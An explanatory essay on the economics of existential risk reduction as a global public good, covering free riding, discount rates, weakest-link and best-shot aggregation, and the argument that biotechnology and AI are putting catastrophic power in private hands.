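# Existential risk reduction as a public good, and the argument that the apocalypse is being privatised

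## What can be public or private: safety, the tools of protection, and the power to destroy

Existential risk reduction lowers the chance that humanity will die out or suffer some other disaster from which it could never recover. Economists and philosophers often call the result a global public good. Preventing human extinction benefits everybody, including people who did nothing to help, so the argument goes that the world spends too little on prevention. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* whether this idea helps with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health for comparison.

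A second argument is that biotechnology and artificial intelligence may soon give companies, laboratories or individuals the means to kill a large part of humanity, a power that for decades only a few governments had. The writer Rob Reid calls this change "privatizing the apocalypse".

Whether the two arguments conflict, as the words "public" and "private" suggest, depends on what is public or private in each.

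### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. He defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers outcomes in which people survive but can never rebuild, or never escape some miserable condition. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out another problem with a definition based on extinction alone. The species will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

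Global catastrophic risks include every existential risk, along with risks of worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples of the recoverable kind include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade. The economics below applies to existential and recoverable risks alike, since a pandemic that killed one person in twenty and then ended would still have crossed every border.

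### Four kinds of good

The economic theory of public goods classifies goods by two tests. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if people can be stopped from using it. The first test comes from a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who traced the theory back to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry. Together, the tests give four kinds of good.

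| | Someone can shut people out | Nobody can shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a dose of vaccine | Common-pool good: ocean fish in a year when harvests fail worldwide |
| **One person's use takes nothing from others** | Club good: a disease-warning service for paying subscribers | Public good: the deflection of an asteroid |

A vaccine dose is a private good because only one person can use it and a clinic can withhold it. Fish in the open ocean are a common-pool resource. Nobody can keep boats out, but in a famine each catch leaves fewer fish for others. An outbreak warning can be a club good because it serves a thousand subscribers as well as it serves ten, but the company that issues it can withhold it from people who do not pay. Deflecting an asteroid is a public good because it protects everyone, and countries that did not contribute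 cannot be excluded.

Goods can move between these categories. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology made it possible to exclude people who don't pay. Whether a good is private depends on law as much as engineering. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because governments prosecute car thieves. The disease-warning service would become a public good if its owner posted the warnings on an open website. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, called the strict definition of a public good "highly restrictive", and few real things meet it perfectly, though asteroid deflection comes about as close as anything.

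A public good need not come from the state, since the definition does not specify a provider. Private lighthouses are the standard example. Their light served every passing ship, and in Britain ship owners often paid for it through dues collected at the ports. This tied the light, which no passing ship could be prevented from using, to a harbour berth, which could be withheld. Governments also sell many private goods, including electricity. Which goods a community should supply through government is a separate question, which Buchanan addressed in a chapter titled *Which Goods Should Be Public*.

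A public good also need not be good for the public. In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003) use "good" for any product, thing or condition, without judging whether it helps or harms. They reserve "public bad" for cases the world agrees are harmful, such as financial contagion. National defence shows why the neutral usage is sensible, since a pacifist receives as much of it as a general does and cannot opt out. Exposure to a world-ending accident is likewise a public bad that reaches everyone equally, whether or not they agreed to it.

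### A $10 billion programme

Suppose a programme to detect and stop new pandemics costs $10 billion and is worth $0.5 billion to each of 100 countries. The benefits total $50 billion, five times the cost, so the world should buy the programme.

Adding up the benefits is the step that sets public goods apart. Only one person eats a given loaf of bread, so the baker compares the cost of the loaf with what that one person will pay. All 100 countries enjoy the same pandemic programme at once, so the cost has to face the sum of what it is worth to all of them. Samuelson's condition states this for a good that comes in larger or smaller amounts. The efficient amount *G* is the one at which

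$$MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + \dots + MB_{100}(G) = MC(G)$$

where $MB_i(G)$ is the marginal benefit to country *i*, meaning what a little more of the good is worth to it, and $MC(G)$ is the marginal cost, meaning what a little more costs to produce. If the pandemic programme could grow in further stages of $10 billion, with the second stage worth $0.2 billion to each country and the third worth $0.08 billion, the second would return $20 billion and the third only $8 billion. The world should build two stages and stop.

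Bergstrom (1993) notes in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that the rule holds when taxes do not distort the economy. Real taxes do distort it, because people change what they do to avoid them, so raising $10 billion usually costs citizens somewhat more than $10 billion. This changes the point at which spending should stop but not the reasoning behind the rule, and a programme with a fivefold return would still be well worth funding.

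None of this tells any single country to pay. Say that the first stage goes ahead as soon as one country signs up, and that the countries that sign split the bill equally. The net gain to each, in billions of dollars, then looks like this:

| Countries that sign | Net gain to each signatory | Net gain to each country that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.5 | +0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 50 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
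| 100 | +0.4 | (none stay out) |

A country that pays for the programme alone loses $9.5 billion. If all 100 sign, each comes out $0.4 billion ahead, but any one of them would come out $0.5 billion ahead if it left the others to pay. Each country therefore does better by staying out, whatever the others decide. If every government acts on this, nobody builds the programme and the world forgoes $40 billion of net benefit.

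Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others, as when 99 countries pay for a programme that also protects a hundredth. *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if no country pays, there is still a free rider problem, but no country is free riding, because there is no programme to benefit from. So when the world has no defence against some threat, no country can be singled out as a free rider.

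An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. In the same example, if one country paid for the whole programme, the other 99 would receive $49.5 billion of benefit that they neither chose nor paid for, which is a positive externality. If a country instead scrapped $10 billion worth of existing laboratory safeguards that protect all 100 countries equally, it would save $10 billion and lose $0.5 billion of its own safety, so by its own count it would be $9.5 billion better off. The other 99 would lose $49.5 billion between them, which is a negative externality. Both externalities arise because the country that pays for the protection receives only a hundredth of the benefit.

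As a forecast, this arithmetic depends on the benefits being evenly spread and every party being purely self-interested. If the programme were worth $12 billion to one large country, that country would build it alone and the other 99 would benefit without paying. People in experiments are also not purely self-interested. In a typical public goods game, ten students each receive €10 and secretly choose how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with €20, while a lone holdout leaves with €28. A purely self-interested student would therefore put in nothing. Yet groups typically contribute between 40% and 60% of the best total, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though contributions shrink as the game repeats. Finance ministries may behave differently from students.

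Within a country, the state can overcome free riding by taxing everyone. Nordhaus (2015), in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, argued that free riding is especially hard to overcome for global public goods because no market or government mechanism deals with them effectively. He cited the failure of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The example above also assumed a known value of $0.5 billion per country, whereas a real government knows its own valuation better than anyone else does and has good reason to understate it when asked to contribute.

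### Three things to keep apart

So far, this report has used "public" to describe a benefit. People who argue about catastrophe also apply the word to the tools that protect against it and to the power to cause it, with a different meaning each time.

Safety is public in the economist's sense when nobody can be excluded from it. Preventing an outbreak, for example, protects everyone. But safety can also be private. A well-stocked bunker protects only the people its owner lets in, and each person who takes a bed leaves one fewer for others.

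The tools of protection include vaccines, screening software, disease surveillance and secure laboratories. In health economics, the World Health Organization's definitions, collected with others in Ress (2013), *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*, distinguish "final" public goods, outcomes such as the eradication of polio, from the "intermediate" ones that help bring them about. Stakeholder Forum's *Global Public Goods Paper* adds that the inputs to a final public good, such as vaccines, can themselves be private goods. Who supplies a tool is a separate question from who may use it, since a company can invent a vaccine and publish the recipe for anyone to copy, while a government can develop one and keep it for its own soldiers.

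The power to destroy is the ability to cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident. It is under private control when a firm, a group or a person has the capability and alone decides who may use it. Instructions for building a dangerous virus, once they are on the open internet, are a public good in the economist's sense, because anyone can read them and no reader uses them up, although the harm they can do also makes them a public bad. Publishing them is also the quickest way to put the capability into private hands. The claim that the apocalypse is being "privatised" is therefore about who decides whether to use the capability, even when the knowledge behind it is public.

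Safety, the tools of protection and the power to destroy can each shift between public and private independently of the other two. For example, a government weapons programme might hold the only samples of an engineered virus while a state laboratory makes the vaccine, and everyone benefits if no outbreak occurs. If a single technician then learns to make the virus at home, the power to destroy is in private hands, but the state still makes the vaccine and everyone still benefits from preventing an outbreak. If a company then takes over vaccine production, the tool of protection becomes private too, but the same people benefit from prevention. Safety itself would become a private good only if people gave up on preventing the outbreak and bought sealed shelters instead.

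The claim that existential risk reduction is a global public good concerns the benefit of safety, while the claim that the apocalypse is passing into private hands concerns the power to destroy. Both can be true, just as clean air is still a public good in a town where a private factory owns the chimney. Bostrom asserted both in a 2002 paper, where he also warned of a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" with a doomsday virus. Neither claim settles who should own the tools of protection, so a person who accepts both could still favour either public or private ownership of the vaccine factory or the most capable AI model.

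But the second claim bears on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can contribute to a public good either by giving up resources or by refraining from something harmful. For anyone who could cause a catastrophe, the contribution that matters is refraining. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that cooperation becomes harder as more people are involved. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, because each knows the other's mind and can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. But a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. If only a few governments can end the world, they can at least watch and bargain with one another. Each private actor who gains that power adds another party whose restraint everyone else depends on.

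## The case that existential risk reduction is a global public good

Nick Bostrom made the argument in one sentence of his 2002 paper, writing that reductions in existential risk "are global public goods and may therefore be undersupplied by the market". He cited Inge Kaul's 1999 book *Global Public Goods* for the claim about public goods and Allan Feldman's 1980 textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* for the claim about markets. He applied a standard result about goods such as national defence to human survival, without building a model of his own.

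Bostrom then concluded that, because existential risks threaten everybody, countering them may take international action, and that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major one. Later in the paper he considered an extreme case in which a laboratory has built a machine that assembles objects atom by atom, other laboratories will soon have one too, and it is much easier to use the machine to make self-replicating devices that destroy the biosphere than to build a defence against them. He wanted responsible countries to regulate the technology together and press the others to join. If persuasion failed, he thought force would be justified, including a pre-emptive strike, but only as much as necessary and perhaps with compensation for the people of the country attacked.

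The economics of public goods does not by itself justify force. A country that pays nothing towards asteroid defence is free riding, but few people would think that a reason to bomb it. The case for force also requires that the country be adding to the danger everyone else faces. Bostrom made this case when he argued that the decision to press ahead without adequate regulation counts as an act of aggression. His argument depends heavily on the coalition being right about the danger. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he warned that governments could use speculative fears to excuse self-serving aggression or oppressive security bureaucracies, and that bad imitations of a rational response could increase existential risk.

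The 2013 paper also contains a stronger claim about priority: that one can make a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction above every other global public good. The argument is mostly multiplication. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. That makes $10^{16}$ future lives. Now reduce the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point:

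$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

A reduction in risk far too small for anyone to measure would save an expected 100 million lives, a benefit few other public goods could match.

Bostrom acknowledged some of the assumptions behind this. Two lives must be worth twice as much as one, and a life must count equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. The calculation also assumes that humanity will last an extremely long time once it has survived the present danger. Harris's *Summary* outlines a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the conclusion by supposing that the risks really are severe. Bostrom called estimates of 10% to 20% for this century fairly typical. If the risk were one in six in this century and every later one, humanity would survive only about five more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, the same tiny reduction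 in this century's risk would save about 50 expected future lives instead of 100 million.

The claim about priority therefore depends on the risk falling steeply later on. Bostrom gave reasons to expect this. For instance, self-sustaining colonies in space would let humanity survive a disaster on one planet, and a civilisation with mature technology would have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make. These are reasonable guesses, but the claim depends mostly on them.

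People also disagree about what the good consists of. *Democratising Risk* objects that the field's usual view of humanity's potential rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. The objection matters less for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, than for the second half of Bostrom's definition, the permanent loss of potential. People who disagree about what humanity should become will not all benefit from protecting one version of that potential.

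### The gap between countries and the gap between generations

Even if a world government overcame free riding on the $10 billion pandemic programme by taxing all 100 countries and weighing the cost against the full $50 billion benefit, it would still count only people alive now.

Bostrom's 2013 paper argues that existential safety is a public good across generations as well as countries, so even a world state might capture only a small fraction of its value. He wrote that the people who could live in future would gladly pay the present generation astronomical sums for slightly more effort to reduce existential risk, but there is no way to arrange the trade. In 2002 he had blamed only the market for undersupplying this safety, but his 2013 argument extends the failure to large nations and even a world government.

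In his May lecture at the University of Tasmania, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh said that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them. Their interests count today only as far as living people care about them. *Policymaking for posterity* notes that, over several decades or centuries, the people who make a decision will not be around to bear its consequences.

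Governments that free ride on one another can negotiate, retaliate and return favours, but nobody can bargain with people who have not been born. Public debt is a partial exception, since a government can borrow to pay for protection now and leave later taxpayers to repay the loan, but people alive today still have to vote for the borrowing.

### How the discount rate changes the answer

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $105 next year is worth $100 today. Over centuries, the choice of rate can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

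Suppose the pandemic in the example could end humanity, so that stopping it benefits every later generation too. Count 40 of them, 25 years apart, which covers the next 1,000 years, and suppose that each would value the programme as much as people do today. If a stage of the programme is worth $B$ to everyone now alive and the discount rate is $r$, its total value is

$$V = B\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{40}\frac{1}{(1+r)^{25k}}\right)$$

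The third stage, worth $8 billion to people now alive, failed the earlier test against its $10 billion cost. Add a fourth that costs the same and is worth just $3 billion to them. In billions of dollars, the totals are:

| Annual discount rate | Value of third stage | Value of fourth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Later generations ignored | 8 | 3 |
| 5% | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| 3% | 15.3 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 36.3 | 13.6 |
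| 0.1% | 208 | 78 |
| 0% | 328 | 123 |

Stages one and two are worth building at any discount rate, because their benefits to people alive now cover their cost. If the world fails to build them, the discount rate can't be the reason, and the likely cause is free riding between countries. The argument over discounting is about how far to go beyond those two stages. If later generations count at all, the third stage is worth building even at a rate of 5%, and the fourth is worth building at 1% but not at 3%.

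Leigh notes that economists often use discount rates of 3% to 5%, which make sense for income. But he points out that applying a 5% rate to lives implies that one person today is worth more than 8 billion people 500 years from now. Baruch Fischhoff raised the same doubt in Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate*, where he asked whether we should discount future lives as we discount future income. One common reason for discounting income is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them, but that doesn't imply that their lives will matter less.

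The risk of extinction is a reason for a small discount, because a later generation cannot benefit if it never exists. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, accounted for this by assuming a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. Bostrom points out that this comes to about 9.5% over a century. A planner who cared equally about everyone but wasn't sure they would all be born would therefore use roughly the 0.1% row of the table.

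Some philosophers would use only the top row. On what Derek Parfit called a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. Anyone who accepts this can still think that the world spends too little on reducing existential risk. Leigh reports calculations by the economist Charles Jones on the risk from AI, some of which justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. In Jones's baseline case the figure is above 8%.

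### Why so little gets spent

Leigh writes the problem as an inequality. Let *M* be the effort that goes into reducing the risk. Then

$$MSB(M) > MPB(M)$$

where *MSB* is the marginal benefit to everyone and *MPB* is the marginal benefit to whoever makes the effort. Free riding and the silence of future generations both widen this gap. But some of the reasons that Leigh and earlier writers gave would hold back spending even in a country that shared the world with nobody else.

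The American judge Richard Posner wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In Project Syndicate's *Coping with catastrophic risks*, he emphasised short terms of office when explaining why governments had not prepared for the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. A once-in-a-century disaster can strike in any year, but has only about a 4% chance of striking during a given four-year term, so a politician who skips the precautions will usually face no consequences. Posner thought that warnings, sirens and better emergency services would have saved many lives and cost much less than the expected losses from tsunamis. Much of that spending would have protected the citizens of the country that paid for it, so free riding can't be the whole explanation.

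Leigh adds that prevention is hard to take credit for. A government that tightens access to dangerous pathogen sequences may prevent a disaster without anyone noticing, whereas everyone can see it respond to a crisis. Voters also have little reason to study existential risk, since one vote changes almost nothing. Attention to the risk is therefore an undersupplied public good too.

Officials who do pay attention still need to decide how much to spend. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, insisted on comparing the annual cost of protection with the annual expected loss, not the whole loss. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so complete protection at $2 billion a year would not be worth the cost. This comparison is useful for tsunamis, which have a historical record, but much harder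 to apply to engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Leigh contrasts these risks with house fires, whose annual frequency of about one in 300 lets insurers set a premium.

Bostrom also argues in his 2013 paper that the chance of error in a study can exceed a very small risk it estimates. If a study puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such study in a thousand contains a fatal mistake, most of the risk probably lies in the chance that the study is wrong. This is a fair reason not to treat a tiny estimate as zero, though it doesn't give a better estimate.

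In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Leigh credits him with the point that reducing this risk combines the difficulties of global coordination and intergenerational policy. Ord also thinks that people in charge cannot imagine such an event happening during their tenure. Lacey reports in *NTI Seminar* that Ord told an audience at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. He suggested starting by spending 1% of world GDP, roughly a trillion dollars a year.

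The ice cream comparison doesn't measure the shortfall. The spending total depends on whether one counts only projects aimed at preventing extinction or also ordinary disease surveillance and nuclear diplomacy. And under Samuelson's condition, the right amount to spend depends on the benefit of the next dollar, which a comparison of totals doesn't show.

Posner's remedies relied heavily on new institutions. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he argued that the task could not be left to scientists and that the law was contributing little. A critical review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) lists a "science court" of experts to examine dangerous government research projects, an international environmental agency under the United Nations, and a federal board that could forbid some research. The reviewer found these impractical and accused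 Posner of being addicted to rule by experts. The accusation is partly fair, because people who disagree about risks often disagree about values, and scientists have no special authority on values. But a vote within one country leaves out foreigners and future generations, who have most of the stake.

Leigh's own proposals are more modest. He wants governments to assess how each new technology affects the chance of extinction, take prevention more seriously, govern frontier technologies with more foresight and cooperate internationally. He also wants economists to study survival as seriously as they study efficiency and fairness. He recommends that a country of Australia's size specialise in a narrow field, such as biosecurity or the evaluation of AI systems, within the international network of AI safety institutes. This advice is sensible but fits his diagnosis poorly, because he attributes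 underinvestment mostly to incentives, and few of these proposals would change what a government gains by leaving prevention to others.

### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

A tragedy of the commons happens when many people share something they can use up, such as a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow, but everyone shares the damage to the grass, so together they ruin the pasture. Discussions of existential risk often use the term, and participants in *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued over whether it applies.

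The opening post argued that people do too little to protect safety, which benefits everybody, because they care more about themselves than about strangers. One participant replied that safety is more like a lighthouse than a shared pasture, because many ships can use the same light but grass eaten by one herd is gone for the others. The usual remedy for overgrazing is an owner who limits entry or charges for it. The participant argued that the difficulty with a lighthouse is knowing how much to build, because there is no price to show what users would pay.

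Another participant answered that "risky behavior is the resource". If the world will tolerate only a limited amount of total risk, the more one laboratory takes, the less remains for the others. This argument works only if somebody enforces the limit. Otherwise, a dangerous experiment in one country doesn't stop another country from running its own.

On a crowded pasture, each extra cow tends to do more damage than the last, but when extinction risks are very large, each extra gamble adds less to the total. Two laboratories that each run a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity create a combined risk of about two in 1,000. If ten laboratories each run a 10% chance, however, the combined risk is about 65%, and an eleventh adds only 3.5 percentage points, because its gamble matters only if none of the others ends humanity. This gives a reckless laboratory an excuse, since its own restraint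 achieves less when the others are more dangerous.

Participants in the thread also discussed self-interest. A herder who limits grazing while the others don't loses income and sees the pasture ruined anyway. One participant observed that someone who single-handedly prevents extinction is far better off even if nobody else helped. Another replied that one person's effort is very unlikely to be decisive, so the expected personal return is still negative. Both can be right, depending on who is acting. A private citizen gains almost nothing by giving up a career to reduce pandemic risk, but a country that values a pandemic programme at more than its full cost should build it.

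Perhaps the most practical objection was that people disagree about which existential risks are real. Herders can see the bare ground and agree to fine anyone who overgrazes, but governments that don't believe in a danger won't accept a penalty for adding to it. Another participant added that disbelief and self-interest are hard to separate, since smokers and tobacco company employees were much less likely than others to think that smoking was dangerous.

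The commons comparison therefore fits the production of danger better than the supply of protection. A laboratory that runs a hazardous experiment keeps the prestige while everyone shares the risk, much as a herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the profit while every herder loses some grazing. Permits, charges and limits on entry, which are used to protect commons, make sense for such experiments but not for vaccine recipes or asteroid surveys, where the aim is to produce more of them and let everyone use them.

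How well such limits work depends partly on how many people are causing the danger. *Addressing catastrophic risks* contrasts the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where BP was in charge and could have made its contractors work more carefully, with the damage to the ozone layer, which involved billions of consumers. When one company is responsible, the threat of paying damages can make it more careful. That threat doesn't work for extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

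### Too little protection and too much danger

The word "undersupply" covers two failures: the world may produce too little protection, and it may produce too much danger. Leigh's lecture separates them with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability of extinction, *A* the stock of dangerous capability and *D* the stock of defensive capacity, so that

$$p = p(A, D)$$

with *p* rising as *A* grows and falling as *D* grows. An extra unit of effort *M* then changes the risk by

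$$\frac{dp}{dM} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial A}\cdot\frac{\partial A}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial p}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}$$

The first product is the effect of restraining dangerous capability, and the second is the effect of strengthening defences. Both are negative, so each measure makes extinction less likely.

Leigh thinks *A* tends to grow too fast because capability brings profits to firms and strategic advantage to states. *D* grows too slowly because much of its benefit goes to rivals and to future generations. He calls this an innovation externality. It goes beyond free riding because a firm that builds a dangerous capability profits from increasing the risk.

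Fixing one failure can leave the other in place. Suppose a company can earn $1 billion from a product that raises the risk of a pandemic, at an expected cost of $5 billion to the rest of the world. The company has a reason to sell it even if the world has already built the best possible detection programme. If governments ban the product instead, the world avoids that cost, but natural pandemics will still occur and nobody will have paid for the equipment to detect them.

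Leigh's proposals on bioterrorism follow this division. To slow the growth of *A*, he proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, securing research on dangerous pathogens and getting better at tracing attacks to their source. To raise *D*, he proposes wastewater monitoring, rapid diagnostics, stockpiles and vaccine methods that work against many diseases. Bostrom had proposed a similar approach in 2002 called "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them.

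The division isn't always clear. Leigh acknowledges that better biological modelling can improve both vaccines and pathogens, so a fund that pays for defensive research may also add to *A*. Bostrom considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally. He made an exception for advances that responsible countries achieved first, which gives every country a reason to consider itself responsible.

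Markets are also only partly to blame for the undersupply of existential risk reduction, because governments create some of the danger themselves. A reviewer at the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, complained that Posner answered every catastrophe with more power for the state and overlooked what the reviewer saw as the greatest threat to human life, the state itself. Nuclear arsenals are the obvious example in support of this, since governments built them with tax money. It doesn't follow that markets would restrain private danger any better, but a remedy that strengthens governments has to account for the danger governments produce.

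The two failures also call for different amounts of cooperation. One country can sometimes make up for everybody else's failure to pay for protection. Bostrom noted in 2013, for example, that any state with a space industry could build a global defence against asteroids by itself. But giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, because a single defector could undo the benefit. Bostrom added that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory.

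## The case that much protection is not a pure public good

Asteroid defence and laboratory caution are both public goods, but the world might easily get enough asteroid defence and far too little caution. So whether people will do too little also depends on how their separate efforts combine and on how much of the benefit goes to whoever pays. Some protection, such as a bed in a bunker, isn't a public good at all.

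### How separate efforts combine

The $10 billion pandemic programme treated one country's money as a perfect substitute for another's. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had traditionally made the same assumption about public goods in general, taking the total to be the sum of what each person contributes. He compared this way of combining contributions, or aggregation rule, with two others. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone receives the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, everyone receives the largest, as when several people try for a prize they will all share.

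Suppose that three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. If $x_i$ is the effort of country *i* and $X$ is the protection that everyone receives, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Formula | Protection from efforts of 2, 5 and 9 | If the lowest effort rises from 2 to 3 | If the highest effort rises from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | $X = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
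| Weakest-link | $X = \min(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best-shot | $X = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free ride. If the country making an effort of 2 cuts back to 1, its own protection falls to 1 along with everyone else's. Under the best-shot rule, the two smaller efforts achieve nothing, so both countries might as well stop and leave the effort to the third. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with summation, undersupply is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under best-shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

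Hirshleifer also thought that the weakest-link rule explains why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, because a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty. This is plausible for a town filling sandbags against a flood, but it offers less hope for prevention, which has to happen before the danger is visible.

Under the weakest-link rule, undersupply is milder but still occurs. In a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) worked through the case of two people who want different amounts. Two countries with an open border, where an outbreak in either will soon reach the other, could face the same problem. If the poorer one is willing to pay for disease surveillance up to level 4 and the richer one up to level 6, both stop at 4, because the richer country gains nothing by going further alone. The efficient level lies somewhere between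 4 and 6. The richer country could do better by paying for some of its neighbour's surveillance, so aid to the country doing least can be in the donor's own interest.

Few real cases fit one rule exactly. Hirshleifer allowed for mixtures of summation and weakest-link by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the larger ones less weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 yield 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75. Disease surveillance may well work like this. An outbreak is most likely to spread unnoticed where surveillance is worst, but a good network elsewhere would still catch it eventually.

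In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett divided global public goods into "single best efforts", "weakest links" and "aggregate efforts", with a chapter on each. He added a chapter on mutual restraint, which he described as agreeing what states ought not to do. A country contributes to restraint by giving up a weapon or a possible discovery, which foreign aid cannot easily replace.

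### Asteroids, smallpox and dangerous experiments

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary in Resources on the 2007 Bali climate talks, describes a hypothetical asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years and almost certainly end the human species. Engineers know several ways to deflect it, and one good effort would be enough. The author is confident that somebody would pay, because a single country would gain even if it covered the entire cost itself. Nearly every other country would free ride, and everyone would survive.

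Free riding can therefore occur without undersupply. The best-shot rule encourages the most free riding, but this does not reduce the supply when one contributor's own stake is large enough.

The example is simplified because it assumes the date of the impact is known. Before astronomers have found an asteroid on course for the Earth, a government has to pay for telescopes to look for one, even though an impact will probably not happen this century. Deflection missions can also fail. If each has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, a second raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%, and a third to 99.2%. A country paying alone would weigh the cost of each extra mission only against its own losses, so it might fund too few.

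Smallpox eradication followed the weakest-link rule, because it could succeed only if every country stopped the virus. When the campaign began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop using a costly and dangerous vaccine. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him, the virus might still be circulating.

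The rule predicts little free riding here, since a country that refuses to take part keeps the disease and the cost of vaccinating against it. The greater danger is that some country cannot do its share. Resources notes that Somalia's government collapsed in 1991 and doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox after that. Funding follows a different rule. Health workers have to reach people in every country, but any donor's money can pay for them, so each donor can still leave the others to pay.

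Restraint from dangerous experiments resembles a weakest-link good, because one reckless laboratory can put everyone at risk. Around 2000, physicists were debating whether two particle collider experiments, RHIC in the United States and ALICE at CERN in Europe, could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might destroy the Earth. Two groups argued that astronomical evidence put a small upper limit on the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) examined their case. Even a small limit can allow a large expected harm, since a one-in-50-million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. Most of the people who would bear that risk live in countries with no say over the experiment.

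The incentives, however, differ from those for smallpox. A country gains very little by skipping vaccination, but a laboratory that runs the experiment may win a Nobel Prize. Suppose 21 countries are each considering an experiment worth $0.9 billion to the country that runs it. Each experiment has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs every country $100 billion, and a second disaster would add nothing to the damage.

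If no other country runs the experiment, running it adds $1 billion to a country's expected losses. That is more than the prize is worth, so the country refrains. If the other 20 all go ahead, there is only an 82% chance that their experiments cause no disaster. Running its own experiment then adds $0.82 billion to the country's expected losses, which is less than the prize, so it goes ahead too. The countries could therefore all refrain or all go ahead, and if they all go ahead, the chance of disaster is 19%. Trust could be enough to keep them all from going ahead. If the prize rises to $1.2 billion, however, each country does better by running the experiment whatever the others do, and only an enforceable agreement will stop them.

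### When one country gains enough to pay alone

The pandemic programme went unbuilt because 100 countries shared its $50 billion benefit equally. If one large country received a quarter of the benefit instead, it would gain $12.5 billion. It could pay the full $10 billion cost itself and still be $2.5 billion better off.

The economist Mancur Olson drew the general lesson in the 1960s. A group will probably get some of its public good if a single member has

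$$F_i > \frac{C}{V}$$

where $F_i$ is that member's fraction of the group's benefit, $C$ is the total cost and $V$ is the total benefit. Here $C/V$ is 10/50, so any country that receives more than a fifth of the benefit has reason to build the programme alone. If the programme were worth $500 billion to the world, a country that received just over 2% would be enough.

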